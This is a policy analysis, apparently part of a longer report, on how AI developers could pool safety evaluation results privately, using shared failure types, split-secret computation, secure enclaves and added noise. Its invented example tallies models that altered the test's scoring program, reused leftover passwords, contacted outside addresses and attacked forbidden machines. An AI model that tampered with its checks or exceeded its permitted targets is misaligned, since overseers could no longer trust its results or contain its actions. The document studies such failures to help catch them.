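A developer that runs 1,000 trials without a failure can conclude that its failure rate is probably below 0.3%. If four developers pool their results and have 4,000 trials without a failure in total, that bound falls to 0.075%, so the evidence appears four times as strong.

That bound applies to each model only if all four share one failure rate. Suppose three of the models never fail and Dogwood's fails in 0.2% of trials. The chance that Dogwood sees no failures in its 1,000 trials is 0.998^1,000, or about 14%. In that case the pooled bound would be 0.075%, although Dogwood's true rate is more than twice that. The bound would still be correct for the four models' average failure rate, which is 0.05%. But for a customer using Dogwood's model, the only good evidence is still Dogwood's own 1,000 trials.

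In the earlier example, the four models clearly do not share one failure rate. If each had a true rate of 2.5%, chance alone would usually give a developer between 15 and 35 failures. Alder and Cedar had fewer, and Dogwood had far more. The pooled rate of 2.5% is an accurate average, but it describes only Birch reasonably well.

Repeated scenarios weaken the evidence further. Suppose the 4,000 clean trials consist of 40 scenarios run 100 times each, and outcomes within a scenario have a correlation of 0.1. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (100 − 1) × 0.1, or 10.9. The pool then contains about as much information as 367 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.075% to roughly 0.8%. Four developers would therefore learn more by pooling results from different scenarios than by pooling results from the same test bought from the same contractor.

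Sorting the failures by type gives the developers more to act on. Here are the same 100 failures in more detail:

| What the model did | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Dogwood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used a password left over from an earlier run | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 14 |
| Altered the program that scored the test | 0 | 20 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| Contacted an address outside the test network | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
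| Attacked a forbidden machine inside the network | 7 | 7 | 5 | 43 | 62 |

All four developers have a problem with old passwords, so one recommendation would help them all. Birch mainly needs to protect its scoring program, and Dogwood needs to find out why its model ignores limits on targets. The three contacts with outside addresses may be the most important result. Alder, Cedar and Dogwood each had one, which an engineer could dismiss as a fluke, but someone who saw all three would look for a common cause.

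The average shows none of this. It would stay at 2.5% if Dogwood halved its failures and the other three's failures rose enough to offset it. Shared failure types are therefore more useful to a small body than averages. They also depend less on members running identical tests, because a developer can check for old passwords without knowing how often they caused problems elsewhere.

Averages are still useful because a list of failure types does not show whether things are getting better, which legislators will reasonably want to know. Engineers also need rough frequencies to decide what to repair first. Failure types have weaknesses too, since developers may disagree about whether a behaviour is a clever solution or tampering. An unusual failure can also reveal which member reported it if only one member sells the kind of product in which it could happen. The body should start with failure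 types, agree on their definitions, and add rates once several members regularly run a common test.

### Calculating a result without collecting the data

The custodian may not need raw records for every question. In the simplest arrangement, its staff write a search program and each developer runs it on its own files. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a similar project at the video platform Dailymotion. Outside researchers developed their code on mock data, and the company reviewed it before it ran on real data that the researchers never saw. The researchers found that Dailymotion's recommendations did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

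AI developers could search for leftover passwords this way and return only the counts. The method requires few resources, but a developer can refuse a question or leave out an awkward file. The custodian would also see each developer's count.

Secure multi-party computation, or joint computation on split secrets, hides even the counts. Each developer splits its number into random-looking pieces, keeps one and gives one to each of the other participants. In this example, everyone keeps only the last three digits of any sum.

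| | Piece for Alder | Piece for Birch | Piece for Cedar | Piece for Dogwood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder splits 12 | 305 | 641 | 188 | 878 |
| Birch splits 30 | 722 | 094 | 560 | 654 |
| Cedar splits 8 | 419 | 237 | 903 | 449 |
| Dogwood splits 50 | 168 | 815 | 346 | 721 |
| Sum of the column | 614 | 787 | 997 | 702 |

Alder's pieces add up to 2,012, and the last three digits are its true count, 12. Birch sees only the piece 641, so it can't infer anything about Alder's count. Each developer adds the pieces it holds and announces the sum. The four sums add up to 3,100, and the last three digits are the total count, 100.

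No member has had to reveal its count, but Dogwood can still subtract its own 50 from the total of 100. The method keeps the inputs private but doesn't limit what people can infer from the result. It also can't detect a false input, so Alder could enter 2 when its real count was 12. Adding four numbers this way is easy, but searching millions of transcripts by the same method would be far slower than an ordinary search.

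Larger jobs can run in a secure enclave, which is isolated hardware whose operator cannot read the data. Trask and colleagues explain how people can check this:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip and publishes certificates that let anyone recognise the chip's signature.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in memory with it.
3. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software that is running.
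4. Each party compares this fingerprint with the one for the software it has inspected. It sends its data only if they match.
5. The enclave runs the code, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

The paper's example is two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. Both inspect a short program that compares two numbers, then send their balances to an enclave running it.

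The parties still have to trust the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer not to work together against them. *Attestable Audits* (2025) lists known types of weakness in such systems. In a side-channel attack, for example, someone infers secrets from indirect signs such as how long a calculation takes. Other attacks interfere with the hardware or make it misidentify which part of memory it is using. A mistake in the approved code could also release more than the parties intended.

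For a joint body, the larger drawback of an enclave may be that no analyst reads the records. An enclave can count failures that somebody has already described, but describing them correctly may require people to read the transcripts. Anthropic, for example, corrected its account of its July incidents only after its staff studied the transcripts more closely. The custodian could use an enclave to search all members' records and then ask for the few transcripts that need a human reader.

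### Why added noise does not work for four developers

Subtracting known figures from a published total reveals the sum of the rest because the total is exact. Differential privacy adds random noise to limit how much the result reveals about any contributor. A privacy parameter sets the limit, and a smaller value gives more protection. With the parameter at 1, changing one developer's figure can make any published answer at most about 2.7 times as likely.

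The amount of noise depends on how far one developer could move the result. Suppose the custodian averages the four rates and treats any rate above 10% as 10%. One developer could then move the average by at most 10 ÷ 4, or 2.5 percentage points. With a common form of noise, the calculation is:

standard deviation of the noise = √2 × (10 points ÷ 4 developers) ÷ 1 ≈ 3.5 points

The true average is only 2.5%, so the noise would usually swamp it. The custodian could easily publish 6%, or a negative rate.

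With 40 developers, the same calculation gives noise of about 0.35 points, which might be tolerable. The airlines' programme has roughly that many members, but frontier AI has fewer developers. The custodian could add much less noise if it protected single trials instead of whole developers. One trial can change the pooled rate by only 0.025 points, so the noise would be about 0.035 points. But this would hide only whether a particular trial had failed, not Dogwood's overall rate, which is what its rivals want to know.

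Repeated publication also weakens the protection. If the custodian published the same average every month with fresh noise added, readers could average the versions and remove much of the noise.

| Method | What it keeps hidden | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer runs the search | Raw records | Each count, to the custodian, and gaps if a developer leaves files out |
| Computation on split secrets | Every developer's input | The exact result, which members can subtract from |
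| Secure enclave | Data and, partly, code | The exact result, and the data if the hardware or approved code has a flaw |
| Added noise | Much of what the result would reveal about one developer | Raw data, to whoever adds the noise, unless combined with another method |

### Two trials of secure enclaves

In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tested an enclave with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, as it was then called. In a real evaluation, Anthropic would want to protect its model and the institute its questions. The test, described in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, was very small. It used GPT-2, which OpenAI had released publicly in 2019, and the questions were five rows from a public biology dataset.

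With everyone on the same call, the parties took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to prepare, approve and run the evaluation. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Beers and Toner give a looser figure of under two hours for the run. Neither figure is much help in estimating how long an evaluation of a frontier model would take. The trial mainly showed that a company and a government institute could agree on code and let an enclave enforce the agreement. OpenMined's own later account, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, acknowledges that the trial did not protect either side's real confidential assets.

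*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a trial for Google DeepMind on 27 August. "Double-blind" here means that the evaluator cannot see the model's weights and the developer cannot see the questions. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unused questions from the industry group MLCommons on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set of questions about harmful content in Singapore.

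| | 2024 trial | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, already public | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, proprietary |
| Questions | Five rows of public data | Two secret sets |
| Cloud company | Microsoft | Google |
| Main gap | No real secrets at stake | Evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code |

The protection in the second trial was incomplete. AVERI would have had to inspect Google's code, or confirm that any hidden parts used only approved functions, to be sure that the code would not copy the questions elsewhere. Rewriting the model's software to allow this proved too much work, and AVERI accepted the gap. Google's own services also signed and verified the enclave's report on its software. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this increases the trust an evaluator must place in Google. They explain the method but give no safety scores, so their paper is evidence only about secrecy.

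Google owned the model and supplied the cloud in that trial. A joint body should, if possible, use a cloud company with no model in the comparison, so that no member hosts an enclave containing its rivals' records, even an encrypted one. The body would also need far more computing power than the 2026 trial, which ran a small model on a single graphics chip. The largest models need many chips linked together, and the 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between those chips could leak information. According to Trask and colleagues, however, the main delay now comes from the time people take to agree on contracts and review code.

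Both trials tested one company's model, so neither shows that rivals would put their data in the same enclave. The joint body may not need them to, because it could keep a secret set of questions and run each member's model on them separately, with the same harness and scoring rules. That would give it comparable scores without pooling transcripts, and no developer could train on the questions. This looks like a better first use of enclaves than combining old records from mismatched tests. The body would still have to decide who may see the scores.

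### Choosing who receives what

The custodian can produce three kinds of output from the same analysis, with less detail as the audience grows.

| Output | In the invented example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Private report to one member | Dogwood's 50 failures by type, with transcripts of the worst and suggested repairs | Other members' counts, the pooled average and any ranking |
| Report to all members | The four failure types, how to search for each, and which repairs worked | Names, counts and transcripts |
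| Public summary | Failure types seen at more than one developer, the number of trials, the test conditions and the recommendations | Working attacks, and any rate that fails the publication rules |

The private report can be the most detailed because Dogwood already owns the records behind it. Choosing a benchmark is harder. Carmakers can safely compare themselves with a group average when the group is large enough, but Dogwood could use an average of four to learn about its three rivals. The custodian should instead compare each member with a fixed target. The panel might decide, for example, that a model should use a leftover password in no more than 1 of 1,000 trials. Dogwood would then learn that its 5 cases were too many, but nothing about Cedar. It would lose the comparison with its rivals, which might have embarrassed it into improving, but it would still know what to repair.

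The private report should go to people beyond Dogwood's testing team. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full audit reports to a company's executives and board, and in some cases to regulators, while outsiders get a summary or a redacted version. A board that receives the report can ask why the same failure appears two years in a row.

The report to all members should focus on failure types and repairs. It could describe a failure as seen by "more than one member" but should avoid exact numbers. "All four members" would reveal that Cedar had the problem, and "three members" would let the member without the problem identify the three that had it.

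This report raises a competition problem, and keeping it secret makes the problem worse. According to the Federal Register notice, the government objected that meat processors could buy Agri Stats' reports but their customers, farmers and workers could not. The settlement would require the company to sell most of its information to anyone on reasonable terms. Those reports covered prices and output, so the comparison with safety failures is loose. Still, the body should avoid giving members statistics about one another that it withholds from the public. If it ever calculates a pooled rate that meets its rules, it should put the rate in the public summary.

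The public summary for the invented test might read:

> Four developers ran 4,000 trials of a test that limited which systems a model could attack. More than one developer found that its model used old passwords, attacked forbidden machines, altered the scoring program or contacted addresses outside the test network. We recommend that every password expire when its run ends and that developers search past runs for contact with outside addresses. The models and their safeguards differ, so these results do not show how often any one model fails.

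Readers may find this frustrating because they cannot tell that one developer produced half the failures. But they can still see what went wrong and ask each developer whether it has adopted the recommendations. Before publishing a report, the staff should test the draft by giving one analyst the previous reports, the members' own public results and one member's private figures. If the analyst can work out another member's count, the staff should remove the statistic that made this possible.
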